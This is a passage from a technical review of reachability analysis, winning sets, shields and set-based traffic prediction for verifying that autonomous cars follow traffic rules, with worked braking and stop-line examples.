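| Four-way intersection | 58 | 181 | 22 ms | 204 ms |

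In the give-way scenario, the car has to stop before a priority road. After 1.8 s, the older method was still tracking states inside the intersection, which it discarded later, when it checked the rules. The newer method had produced a single base set, which lay before the intersection. The computation times cover only the sets, not building the automaton, which took about 1 ms for the motorway and 10 ms for the intersections. Including it nearly doubles the shortest intersection time, but the newer method is still much faster.

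Lercher and Althoff also ran their program on 125 recorded scenes from a German motorway with three lanes and an on-ramp. They chose only scenes in which vehicles joined the motorway, so that the rule about joining vehicles would apply. With a horizon of 2.4 s, three quarters of the computations finished within 70 ms. Eleven took more than 100 ms, and the slowest, with three joining vehicles, took 332 ms.

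They compare these times with the 2.4 s horizon and conclude that the method appears fast enough for real-time use. A stricter standard is how often a car replans. Kochdumper and Bak, for instance, replan every 0.3 s in a driving simulator. The typical scene leaves plenty of time within that interval, but the computation for the slowest scene would have exceeded it before the planner started. The timed runs covered only collision avoidance, the joining-vehicle rule and a ban on reversing, and the prototype still lacked predicates for many other rules.

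### What an empty set proves

If the reachable set is empty, no compliant trajectory exists within the horizon, provided that the model covers everything the car can do and the predictions of other traffic are right. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a use that needs only this implication. When a planned trajectory breaks a rule, a program tries different repairs and abandons each one as soon as its reachable set becomes empty.

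A non-empty set proves much less than an empty one, because the modelled car may brake harder than the real car can. Suppose the model allows 6 m/s² of braking, the limit that Irani Liu and Althoff used in both of their papers. From 20 m/s, the modelled car needs (400 − 100)/12 = 25 m to slow to 10 m/s, which is exactly the distance to the sign, so the set stays non-empty however far ahead the program computes it. But the real car can brake at only 5 m/s² and needs 30 m, so it will break the speed limit whatever it does. With the 11.5 m/s² that Lercher and Althoff allow, the program would still find compliant states when the car was 13.1 m from the sign.

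Even if the car could brake at 6 m/s², most of the states in the set would be useless. After one second, the modelled car may be anywhere between 8 m from the sign at 14 m/s and 5 m from it at 20 m/s. Only the first state, which requires full braking from the start, still allows the car to meet the limit at the sign. The program keeps the others because it deletes only whole base sets, and it keeps a base set if any state in it has a successor. These extra states only waste space for a planner, but they make the set unusable as a safeguard for single actions.

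*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) relies more heavily on the sets. A large language model ranks driving actions, and the program translates each action into a formula and computes its reachable set. If the set stays non-empty up to the horizon, the program treats the action as verified. In one test, a car was approaching an intersection at 7.7 m/s, and the model's first choice was to accelerate and move to the right lane. The set for this action shrank until, at step 24 of 25, the predicted position of the vehicle ahead covered all of it. The program rejected this action and the model's second choice. The set for the third choice, to slow down and stay in lane, remained non-empty, and a planner found a trajectory inside it.

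The rejections were sound, given the predictions, but they also depended on the horizon. With 23 steps instead of 25, the first action would have passed. The planner was needed to confirm the accepted action, because the sets in *SanDRA* are also outer approximations and only an actual trajectory shows that the car can carry out the action. *SanDRA* also describes executing a verified action directly, without such a planner. In that case, a non-empty set alone does not justify calling the action safe. Much of the protection comes from the fail-safe trajectories that the method computes in parallel.

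Lercher and Althoff call the reachable set a preparatory step that "does not replace specification-compliant motion planning", and leave it to the planner to guarantee that the trajectory complies. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025), in *No More Traffic Tickets*, likewise combine reachability analysis with other methods, including trajectory repair and fail-safe planning. Manzinger and colleagues' algorithm moves on to the next corridor if it cannot find a trajectory in the current one.

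Kochdumper and Bak tested planners with corridors in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Their program found a corridor in every scenario. A planner that assembles trajectories from ready-made manoeuvres solved 11% of the scenarios on its own and 60% with the corridors, mostly because it ran out of time less often. A second planner only followed a reference trajectory inside the corridor and had no collision constraints of its own. It solved 91% of the scenarios, but in 7% the car hit something or left the road.

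They also remove some of the useless states. After computing a corridor forwards, their program works backwards from the states in the last set that reach the goal, keeping at each step only the states from which some permitted acceleration leads into the next set. For our car, with 6 m/s² of braking and the speed limit at the sign as the goal, the only state left after one second is 14 m/s at 8 m. The real car cannot reach it, because it is still travelling at 15 m/s after a second of full braking.

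Lowering the braking figure in the model would fix this example, but an empty set would then no longer prove that compliance is impossible. With 4 m/s², the program would find no compliant trajectory for a car at 20 m/s and 35 m from the sign, although the real car needs only 30 m. Proving that compliance is impossible requires a model that allows every motion the car can make, while proving that it is possible requires one that allows only motions the car can always make.

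## From which states can compliance be guaranteed?

Forward sets can include states from which a violation is certain. To compute the winning set, a program works backwards from the violations and removes every state from which the car has no guaranteed way to avoid them. The same basic step applies to a table of twenty states and to a differential equation.

### One step back

Let S be a set of states. Its controlled predecessor contains the states from which a single action leads into S whatever the disturbance does:

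Pre(S) = {x : some action a gives f(x, a, w) ∈ S for every w in W}.

As before, W is the set of possible disturbances. The agent chooses a before it knows w, so a has to work for every w in W. For a rule with memory, the pair (x, q) of physical state and automaton state replaces x.

For an "always" rule, the program begins with S₀, which contains every pair that breaks no rule now. It then repeats

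Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∩ Pre(Sₖ)

until a round removes nothing.

We can do this by hand for a car on a road divided into cells. The car has d free cells between it and a stop line, so it is in the last cell when d = 0. Its speed, from 0 to 3, is the number of cells it moved in the last step. At each step, it can keep its speed or change it by 1, and then it moves that many cells. At speeds 2 and 3, the disturbance may make it slip one cell further. The car may cross the line only after standing in the last cell for two steps, a small version of the three-second wait at a stop sign. The automaton is in q₀ before the wait, q₁ after one step of standing, and q₂ after two.

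Most pairs need no calculation. A standing car can remain standing, and in q₂ the car is free to go. That leaves the moving cars in q₀. With up to four free cells, there are 15 such pairs:

| Speed | Free cells removed in round 1 | Free cells removed in round 2 | Free cells that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 0 | none | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 4 |

The pair with speed 3 and three free cells survives round 1, because a car that brakes to speed 2 stays in front of the line even if it slips. Round 2 removes it, because a slip would put the car in the last cell at speed 2, where it can no longer stop, and round 1 already removed that pair. It would have remained on a road without slipping. Round 3 removes nothing, and the calculation ends with ten pairs.

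The remaining pairs also determine which actions are acceptable. At speed 3 with four free cells, the car must brake. A car stopped in the last cell must stay there in q₁ but may drive off in q₂.

### Why no larger set would do

When the calculation stops, the final set S lies inside Pre(S), so from every pair in S, some action leads to a pair in S whatever the disturbance. This makes S a controlled invariant set. A car that always takes such an action never breaks the rule, so every pair in S is winning.

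None of the removed pairs is winning. If a pair was removed in round 1, then for every action some disturbance leads directly to a violation. If it was removed in a later round, then for every action some disturbance leads to a pair removed earlier. Disturbances can therefore force a violation within as many steps as there were rounds. There are smaller controlled invariant sets, such as the set of all standing cars, but S contains them all.

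The calculation must end if there are finitely many pairs, because every round except the last removes at least one. If there are infinitely many, a program may have to stop early. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which the car can guarantee compliance for k more steps. This is an outer approximation of the winning set, so it may include states from which the car cannot guarantee compliance indefinitely. For example, stopping after round 1 would have kept the state with speed 3 and three free cells. Anyone who stops early therefore has to prove separately that the remaining set is invariant.

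### Reaching a goal, and reaching it in time

A car that parks three cells before the line and stays there forever never breaks the stop rule. If the specification also requires the car to cross eventually, the program has to build a second set outwards from the goal. R₀ contains the pairs in which the car has crossed lawfully, and each round adds the compliant pairs from which one action leads into the set:

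Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ (S₀ ∩ Pre(Rₖ)).

Rₖ contains the pairs from which the car can guarantee crossing within k steps. A car that has finished its wait needs one step, and a car that has stood for one step needs two. A car rolling into the last cell at speed 1 needs three. The car needs four steps with one free cell, five with two, and six with three. By round 7, Rₖ includes every pair in the winning set, so in this example any car that can keep the stop rule can also cross.

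A deadline limits the number of rounds. Requiring the car to cross within five steps excludes every pair with three or more free cells, although the car could obey the stop rule forever from any of those pairs that are winning.

Without a deadline, staying in the set of states from which the car could succeed doesn't guarantee that it will. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) gives a counterexample with two states, 0 and 1. The system can move to either state at every step and must eventually reach 1. Because 1 is always one step away, staying at 0 looks as good as moving, so a controller can stay at 0 forever and fail without leaving the set.

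Their remedy adds to the state a timer that falls by one at each step. Failing to reach the goal before the timer runs out then counts as a violation, which turns "eventually" into an "always" rule with a countdown. For systems without disturbances, So and colleagues prove that staying in the set is enough if every "until" and "eventually" in the specification has a time limit, or if the specification contains neither operator.

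### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies this calculation to learning agents, treating it as a game between the agent and its surroundings. A program called a shield permits only actions that keep the game in the winning set.

Building a shield takes two automata. The specification automaton represents a rule whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. The abstraction is a finite description of how the surroundings can respond to each action. A program pairs their states, removes the pairs from which the agent cannot guarantee compliance, and lists for each remaining pair the actions that can lead only to other pairs that remain or back to the same one.

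The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. If the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. Both limits come from working backwards and are not part of the specification.

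The agent in this example is learning to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The abstraction leaves out the heater because heating doesn't affect overflow. An advantage of this approach is that the model has to cover only what matters for the rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice can rule out. Both results require the abstraction to include everything the real system can do. If the real tank does something the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won by the agent, and the guarantee no longer holds.

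A coarse abstraction restricts the agent more than necessary. Suppose we divide the states of the car approaching the speed-limit sign into cells, and one cell covers distances from 30 to 35 m and speeds from 20 to 22 m/s. At 20 m/s and 30 m, the car can just comply, but at 22 m/s it needs 38.4 m, so the program has to remove the whole cell. If the abstraction includes all the real car's movements, the remaining cells contain only winning states and form an inner approximation of the exact set, as a safeguard requires. Smaller cells would make the approximation closer, but the number of cells grows quickly as they shrink.

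### From yes or no to a margin

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the standard method for continuous systems. It records a number for each state rather than whether the state is winning. Let g(x) be the margin by which the car complies in state x, negative if it is breaking the rule. The value V(x) is the smallest margin from x onwards if the agent acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The winning set consists of the states where V(x) ≥ 0.

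For the speed limit, the margin beyond the sign is 10 − v. Before the sign no limit applies, so we can set the margin to 10, the largest it could be. A car travelling at 20 m/s then has these values:

| Distance to the sign | Speed at the sign under full braking | V |
|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 7.1 m/s | 2.9 |
| 30 m | 10 m/s | 0 |
| 25 m | 12.2 m/s | −2.2 |

In discrete time, the value satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), maxₐ min_w V(f(x, a, w)) }.

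The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the smallest margin from the next state onwards. Reinforcement learning uses a similar relation, called a Bellman equation, that adds up rewards instead of taking a minimum. We can solve the equation for V by starting with V = g and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. After k rounds, the states with V ≥ 0 are exactly the set Sₖ from before, because the outer minimum corresponds to the intersection and "maxₐ min_w" corresponds to Pre.

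In continuous time, f gives the rate at which the state changes, and the equation becomes

min{ ∂V/∂t + maxₐ min_w ∇V · f(x, a, w), g(x) − V } = 0.

The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. Wherever V is below g, the worst moment is still to come and V stays constant if both sides play optimally, whereas V equals g when the worst moment is now. A program starts with V = g at the end of the horizon and solves the equation backwards in time.

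Over an infinite horizon, the discrete equation has a defect. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, note that the repeated update is not a contraction, which means that it doesn't necessarily bring two different guesses closer together. In fact, any constant below the lowest value of g also solves the equation, so a learning algorithm could settle on a wrong answer. The usual repair, which Rao and colleagues adopt, is a discounted version:

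V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), maxₐ min_w V(f(x, a, w)) }.

This has exactly one solution for each γ below 1, but the solution can overestimate the true value. Suppose the margin is 1 now and will be −0.1 from the next step on, whatever the agent does. The true value is −0.1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the state counts as winning although a violation is certain. With γ = 0.95, the value is −0.045, which is correctly negative. The discounted set is an outer approximation that shrinks to the true set only as γ approaches 1.

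The more serious limit is the number of state variables. A program usually stores V on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and five need 10 billion, or 40 GB at four bytes each. Chen, Tam and colleagues put the practical limit at five variables in *Signal Temporal Logic meets Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. The point-like car from the previous section has four, which leaves only one to describe another vehicle. Researchers also train neural networks to approximate V for larger systems, but a network's output is not a guarantee until someone has verified it.

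### Sets for each temporal operator

Chen and colleagues showed how to combine such computations for formulas in signal temporal logic. They work from the innermost part of a formula outwards and find a value function for each operator:

- "Not" reverses the sign of the value. They first rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates.
- "Or" takes the larger of two values, which corresponds to the union of two sets.
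- φ U ψ gives the states from which the system can reach the set for ψ within the time interval while staying in the set for φ. "Eventually" is the same without the condition φ.
- "Always φ" gives the states from which disturbances cannot force the system out of the set for φ during the interval.

Every temporal operator costs one Hamilton-Jacobi computation, while "not" and "or" cost almost nothing.

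The union can leave out winning states when there are disturbances. Suppose another driver's behaviour decides whether our car can overtake or must stay behind. The car may be able to guarantee that one of the two will happen, but not which one. Its state is then in neither set, so it is not in the union. A safeguard that uses the union is still safe, because every state in the union is winning.

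Their main test was an overtaking manoeuvre on a two-lane road, which they also ran with small wheeled robots in place of cars. The robot had to avoid collisions, always be able to return to the right lane within 5 seconds, and either pass a slow vehicle within 25 seconds or stay behind it. The disturbance was a vehicle in the left lane, which could drive at any speed within a given range. The state had five variables, four for the robot and one for the position of the vehicle in the left lane. The slow vehicle needed no variable because it moved at a constant speed.

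The robot waited until the vehicle in the left lane was far enough ahead for overtaking to succeed even if that vehicle slowed down drastically. The value function determined this distance, so nobody had to choose it. In a second run, the vehicle in the left lane moved too slowly, and the robot did not overtake.

Computing the value function took about eight hours on a laptop, or about three for a simpler example with a left turn. One computation covers every starting state in the same scene, but a new road layout requires another. The forward sets in the previous section took milliseconds to compute, which is much of their appeal for driving.

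The grid also has to be fine enough. In one run of the left-turn example, the robot should have stopped before the intersection but drifted slightly into it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid and a controller that kept jumping between its extreme settings. The proof applies to the exact value function, but the robot was using an estimate that nobody had shown to be an inner approximation.

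### Two rules that the car can keep only separately

The list above does not include "and". Intersecting the winning sets for φ and ψ, or taking the smaller of the two values, is not a correct way to find the winning set for "φ and ψ". These operations are correct for a single trajectory, because it satisfies "φ and ψ" exactly when it satisfies both.

The car at 20 m/s, 50 m before the 10 m/s sign, needs only 30 m to slow down, so it can keep the speed limit. It can also keep the rule against abrupt braking, which limits deceleration to 2 m/s², from any state, for instance by never braking. This state is therefore in both winning sets. But to keep both rules together, the car needs (20² − 10²)/(2 × 2) = 75 m to slow down, and it has only 50 m.

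| Rule | Winning set before the sign | Highest speed at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | v² ≤ 100 + 10d | 24.5 m/s |
| No braking above 2 m/s² | every state | no limit |
| Both | v² ≤ 100 + 4d | 17.3 m/s |

A safeguard that checked the two sets separately would not detect the conflict at first. Braking at 2 m/s² is acceptable under both rules at 50 m and for the next 33 m. The car is then 16.7 m from the sign and travelling at 16.3 m/s, exactly on the edge of the winning set for the speed limit. From there it has to brake at 5 m/s² to meet the speed limit, but at no more than 2 m/s² to comply with the other rule. By then, the conflict has been unavoidable for almost two seconds.

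This follows from the definition of Pre. A state belongs to Pre(A ∩ B) only if a single action leads into both A and B, whereas it belongs to Pre(A) ∩ Pre(B) even if reaching A and reaching B require different actions. The intersection of the winning sets is therefore an outer approximation of the joint winning set. It can still serve as a starting point, because applying S ∩ Pre(S) to it with both rules in force removes the states in which the rules conflict. Engineers face the same problem when they split a large system into smaller parts to save computation and then intersect the results.

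*Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) states that the value of the combined task "eventually reach a goal and always stay safe" is never higher than the smaller of the two separate values, and is strictly lower when no single sequence of actions achieves both.

Some researchers knowingly accept this error in their systems. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate an operator's commands into signal temporal logic. A filter splits the formula into parts joined by "and", and checks whether the robot's starting state lies in the set for each part. The filter correctly rejected an impossible mission that ChatGPT-4o had judged feasible. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a mission can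 pass every separate check and still be impossible. Their planner then looks for a trajectory, which should expose such a mission before the robot moves, but a safeguard for single actions has no such second check.

The filter can also be too strict. In some settings, it replaces φ U ψ with the requirement that φ hold for the whole time interval and ψ hold at some point within it. "Stay out of the intersection until the light is green" then becomes "stay out of the intersection for the whole interval", so the filter rejects missions that the robot could carry out.

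Chen and colleagues avoid the conflict by handling the rules in sequence. They first compute the value function for φ and use it to find the set of controls compatible with φ. When the margin for φ reaches a chosen floor, this set contains only controls that prevent it from falling further under any disturbance. Above the floor, every control is allowed. They then compute the set for ψ with the agent restricted to these controls. For our car, this means first imposing the braking limit of 2 m/s² and then computing the winning set for the speed limit, which gives the correct condition, v² ≤ 100 + 4d.

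This method may miss some winning states because controls are chosen for φ before ψ is considered. Chen and colleagues tested it on a point that can accelerate at up to 0.5 in either direction. After five seconds, its position had to be within 0.5 of zero and its speed within 0.2. The computed set lay inside the exact one, so it was a valid inner approximation. They did not establish how much the result depends on which rule is handled first.

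### Exact sets for combined goals

Several papers in 2026 showed how to compute the value of combined goals exactly, without giving one rule priority. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) address the simplest case, "eventually reach a goal and always follow a rule", in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*.

Suppose the car must pass a checkpoint 20 m before the sign and also keep the speed limit. If it passes the checkpoint at 20 m/s, it has reached its goal without breaking a rule, but it will be too fast at the sign. We therefore make the goal stricter. We first compute the winning set for the speed limit, which at 20 m contains speeds up to √(100 + 200) = 17.3 m/s. We then compute the states from which the car can reach the checkpoint at 17.3 m/s or less. These are exactly the states from which it can meet both requirements.

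Sharpless and colleagues extend this idea to longer formulas. A system that must visit two places in either order while avoiding walls has to reach one of them safely, in a state from which it can still safely reach the other. The value for "still reach the other" comes from a smaller problem of the same kind, so the program solves the smallest problems first. For N places there are 2ᴺ − 1 problems, which is 3 for two places and 1,023 for ten. Sharpless and colleagues also treat tasks that a system must repeat forever, such as patrolling between two points. The values for these tasks depend on one another in a loop, so they derive a new discounted equation to solve for them.

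Neither this work nor that of So and colleagues includes disturbances, so neither covers other drivers who may behave badly. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) adds an adversarial disturbance over a finite horizon. It considers tasks in which a system must reach a goal while keeping a constraint and then complete a second task. It proves that the two-stage calculation remains exact if postponing the second task never makes it easier. This condition holds for "reach a goal and always keep a rule", and for visiting several places before a common deadline as long as the constraints do not become stricter along the way.

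Their counterexample shows how the two-stage calculation can otherwise fail. A disturbance alone moves a point along a line at a velocity between −1 and 1. The point must visit one region and later a second, avoiding an obstacle between the two visits. The first region is open twice, once before the obstacle appears and once after it has gone. If the point drifts upwards, the early visit counts, and the point passes above the obstacle. If it turns back and hits the obstacle, it can still make the late visit, and the collision doesn't matter because it happened before that visit. The point therefore succeeds whatever the disturbance does. But while it drifts upwards, it is never both in the first region and certain to avoid the obstacle afterwards, so the two-stage calculation wrongly gives the starting state a negative value.

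Giving way at an intersection probably fails the condition too. The car has to reach the line and then cross without hitting anyone, and crossing becomes easier once the other vehicle has passed. The resulting error is on the safe side, because a car that reaches the line in a state from which it can guarantee the crossing has a strategy for the whole task. Every state that the calculation accepts is therefore winning, though it may miss some winning states from which the car would have to adapt to what the other vehicle does.

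## How can the guarantee cover other traffic and the time after the planning horizon?

A winning set protects the car only against the disturbances in W. On a road, these are mostly the movements of other traffic, and if W contains every conceivable movement, there may be no winning states left. Predicted areas grow so quickly that a program can use them only for a few seconds ahead, but the car also has to be safe after the plan ends.

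### Which movements to expect

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) compares three ways to treat other traffic. One is to predict only the most likely behaviour, for example that everyone continues at their present speed. This leaves the car the most room but may cause a collision if somebody does something else.

Another approach is to account for every movement that other vehicles could physically make. A vehicle that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction can move 4 m sideways in one second, which is more than the width of a lane. Under this assumption, the agent's car could never safely pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road.

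Koschi takes a middle course and allows for every movement that is physically possible and permitted by traffic rules. This includes emergency braking, full acceleration and rapid lane changes, but not an oncoming vehicle swerving into the car's lane. The resulting guarantee, called legal safety, is that the car never collides with anyone who keeps the rules. It can't prevent all accidents, since another driver can still run into the back of the car.

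The guarantee therefore uses traffic rules both as requirements on the car and as assumptions about other road users. These assumptions need not be complete. The program starts with all physically possible movements and removes those that the formalised rules forbid, so a missing rule only makes the predicted area larger than necessary, which is safe. A rule stricter than the law would make the area too small, because it would exclude some legal movements.

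### Set-based prediction step by step

For each traffic participant and each short time interval, Koschi and Althoff's method computes an area that contains every place the participant could occupy without breaking a rule.

Because sensors are inexact, the program starts from a set of positions, speeds and headings that must contain the true state. By default, it then assumes that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² and move at no more than 2 m/s. It assumes that motor vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² and drive at no more than 1.2 times the speed limit, since slight speeding is common.

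A reachable set based on all the limits at once would be hard to compute, so the program computes several simpler sets, each based on only some of the limits, and intersects them. Each set contains every permitted movement, so the intersection does too.

A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s would be 3 m further on after two seconds without accelerating. Accelerating at up to 1 m/s² in any direction can change this position by up to 2 m, so the first set is a disc with a radius of 2 m centred on that point. It reaches 5 m ahead, but the pedestrian would have to speed up to 3.5 m/s to get there. The second set accounts for the speed limit of 2 m/s and ends 3.9 m ahead but, unlike the first, also extends well behind the starting point. The intersection of the two sets covers only 1 to 3.9 m ahead.

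The program computes each set for a whole time interval to catch collisions between time steps. It enlarges the set by the size of the participant's body, then removes the places that the rules forbid that participant to enter, such as lanes for oncoming traffic. It also removes the space that a merging driver must leave free in front of the car. The program must use an inner approximation of this space, because removing too much would exclude places where a driver may lawfully be.

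Because the sensors can't detect every road user, the program looks for places where a lane, cycle path or pavement crosses the edge of the car's field of view. It adds a phantom participant wherever someone emerging could affect the car. A phantom vehicle on a crossing road may have any speed up to the assumed maximum, while one ahead in the car's own lane is assumed to be stationary. In a simulated intersection with a sensor range of 33 m, the program added three moving vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles.

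Because of the stationary phantoms, the car must drive slowly enough to stop within the road it can see. With 33 m of visible road, braking of 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.5 s, it can drive at no more than 15.8 m/s.

### When someone breaks a rule

If a participant does something that the prediction excluded, the program relaxes the limit in question for that participant:

| What the sensors detect | What the program then assumes |
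|---|---|
| A vehicle accelerates or brakes at more than 8 m/s² | A limit 0.5 m/s² above the measured value |
| A vehicle exceeds 1.2 times the speed limit | A new factor, 0.1 above the measured one |
| A vehicle reverses | It may continue to reverse |
| A vehicle enters a lane for oncoming traffic | It may use lanes in both directions |
| A vehicle leaves the road | It may go anywhere that its acceleration allows |

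The wider prediction applies only from the next planning cycle. A vehicle that crosses the centre line has already left the area where the car's current plan assumed it would stay, and the car may not find a new plan that avoids the vehicle. Widening the prediction helps the car respond to a violation, but the original guarantee did not cover that violation.

In earlier comparisons with recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, all of them stayed within the predicted areas. In March 2019, Koschi ran the prediction in a BMW on four drives along a 17 km route on public roads near Munich. The prediction took about 10 ms per cycle on average. The program had to raise the acceleration limit for 0.03% of motor vehicles and 6.91% of pedestrians. In 31% of cases, it stopped assuming that cyclists would stay in their mapped lanes.

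Koschi attributes most of these changes to measurement errors and gaps in the car's model of its surroundings. He considers the default limits reasonable because the new values were only slightly higher on average. That judgment is fair for vehicles, whose limit rose from 8 to 9.5 m/s². But the limit for pedestrians more than doubled, from 1 to 2.18 m/s², and only 0.5 m/s² of that was the added margin, so either the default is too low or the sensors were too noisy for that default.

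### Why a few safe seconds are not enough

Suppose our car is 15 m behind another vehicle, and both travel at 20 m/s. Our car can brake at 5 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 s, while the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s². If the vehicle ahead brakes fully, the gap is still 4.6 m after two seconds. A two-second plan is therefore free of collisions whatever the vehicle ahead does. But half a second later, our car hits it at 10 m/s unless there is room to swerve. A planner with a longer horizon would detect this collision, but its plan could still end in another state from which a collision is unavoidable.

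Koschi therefore requires the plan to end in a state from which the car can avoid collisions forever, as long as other traffic stays within the prediction. Pek and Althoff call such states invariably safe, and in 2018 they published an efficient way to compute them. These states thus form a winning set for the rule "never collide", with the permitted movements of other traffic as the disturbances.

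For a car that follows another vehicle, the basic condition is the safe distance from the tailgating rule:

d ≥ v²/(2B) − vₒ²/(2Bₒ) + vt.

Here d is the gap, the subscript marks the vehicle ahead, and the other symbols are the same as in the tailgating rule. In the example, the car needs a gap of 40 − 25 + 10 = 25 m. With that gap, it can stop behind the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop, and gentler braking leaves more room. Once both have stopped, the car can stay where it is. The condition also relies on drivers behind the car keeping their distance and on merging drivers leaving enough space.

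Comparing stopping points is not sufficient if the car is faster than the vehicle ahead when it begins to brake but stops sooner. The two can then collide while both are still moving. In that case the condition becomes

d ≥ (v − vₒ)t + Bₒt²/2 + (v − vₒ + Bₒt)²/(2(B − Bₒ)).

The first two terms give how much the gap shrinks during the reaction time, and the third gives how much it then shrinks until the speeds match. Consider a car at 25 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², behind a truck at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s². With the same reaction time, the first formula requires a gap of 11.6 m and the second 12.5 m. Starting 12 m apart, the car would hit the truck after about 2.4 s, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the truck's.

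Both conditions consider only braking. They leave out states from which the car could escape by changing lanes, so they give an inner approximation of the exact set. Some tests with reinforcement learning agents use such braking sets.

Standing still can also be invariably safe, but only in some places. Koschi allows a plan to end with a stop only in designated areas, such as the rightmost lane far enough from an intersection.

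### Carrying the guarantee from one plan to the next

The car doesn't have to be in an invariably safe state all the time, but it always needs a verified way to reach one. In a method that Koschi developed with Pek, Manzinger and Althoff, a separate planner proposes an intended trajectory in each cycle. The planner may be a neural network, and the method doesn't rely on it to be safe. A verification program then does the following:

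1. It predicts the areas that other traffic could occupy.
2. It checks that the first part of the intended trajectory, 0.6 s long in the experiments, avoids these areas.
3. It looks for a fail-safe trajectory that continues from the end of this part, avoids the predicted areas and brings the car to a stop in a safe place. It searches for this trajectory within driving corridors.
4. If it finds one before the intended trajectory is due to start, the car switches to the new plan. Otherwise, the car continues with the previous verified plan.

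The proof that this keeps the car safe is by induction. The car starts out parked in a safe place. Suppose that in some cycle it has a verified plan. If the next check succeeds, the car gets a new plan that also ends safely. If the check fails, it keeps the old plan, which brings it to a safe stop. Either way, it has a safe plan for the following cycle.

The old plan remains valid because it was based on a prediction that already included every permitted movement of the other vehicles. As time passes, each vehicle makes one of these movements, which rules out others. A new prediction with the same limits and exact measurements therefore lies within the old one.

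The verified plan shows that the car's current state is in the winning set, so the program does not need to compute the whole set. But the result applies only to the rules the program checked. Koschi's fail-safe trajectories avoid collisions, stay on the road and respect the speed limit. Other rules would need further constraints. For a rule with memory, the plan would have to end in a physical state and an automaton state that together allow the car to comply forever. The proof also assumes that the car follows its plan exactly, and Koschi refers to a separate method for handling control errors and collisions between time steps.

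The researchers tested the method offline on recorded city traffic, with three planners. One ignored all other traffic, to imitate a reinforcement learning agent that had not yet learned to avoid collisions. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the verification program made this planner's car brake at up to 6 m/s² and wait for less than two seconds before it turned safely. In another scene, a pedestrian looking at his phone stepped into the road. The car avoided him with all three planners, but the researchers had relaxed the limits for him in advance because he seemed inattentive. The test therefore doesn't show that the default prediction would have included his crossing.

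A test car ran a simpler version in a parking lot in 2018. It drove at 2 m/s, and every plan ended with braking to a standstill within 1.6 s. When a pedestrian blocked its path, the car could not verify a new plan, so it stopped. It drove on after the pedestrian walked away.

A plan that ends safely can still be less robust in some parts than in others. While overtaking, a car may pass through a stretch where it can no longer be sure of falling back and cannot yet be sure of completing the manoeuvre if an oncoming driver breaks the rules. Koschi and colleagues call this stretch a safety-critical passageway and add a penalty for it to the planner's objective, which favours trajectories with short passageways or none.

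### Does worst-case prediction bring the car to a standstill?

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that worst-case assumptions make plans inefficient or impossible, especially in dense traffic. If a vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², its possible distance from its expected position grows with the square of time, and after four seconds it could be up to 24 m ahead or behind. Several such vehicles may leave no free space for the car.

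Koschi first answers that traffic rules remove much of this area. A merging driver, for example, has to leave a safe distance, so the car always keeps some room ahead. The predicted areas also restrict only the fail-safe trajectory and the short first part of the intended one. The car can plan the rest based on what other drivers will probably do.

In the drives near Munich, a planner found a safe trajectory in all but a few situations. One failure occurred because the car's model of the road did not include its right of way over an oncoming vehicle. But Koschi computed the trajectories after the drives, because the authorities had not yet approved the method for steering the car. Each trajectory started from where the test car was, rather than from where the method's earlier decisions would have taken it. The results suggest that a safe trajectory usually exists, but they do not show how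 quickly a car that depends on one would get through traffic.

Yang and colleagues instead learn the limits for each driver. Their program records a vehicle's accelerations and fits the smallest ellipse that contains them. When a new acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the program enlarges it. In the tests, the initial ellipse covered accelerations along the road of only ±0.2 m/s², which gives an uncertainty of 1.6 m after four seconds instead of 24 m.

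The program combines this with contingency planning by computing two trajectories that share their first steps, about 0.4 s in the tests. One is planned for the case where other vehicles keep their speed, and the other stays clear of every position they could reach within the learned limits. Koschi's method looks for the fail-safe trajectory only after the planner has chosen the intended one. This program optimises both together, so the first steps already allow for a possible emergency and switching to the fail-safe trajectory can be less abrupt.

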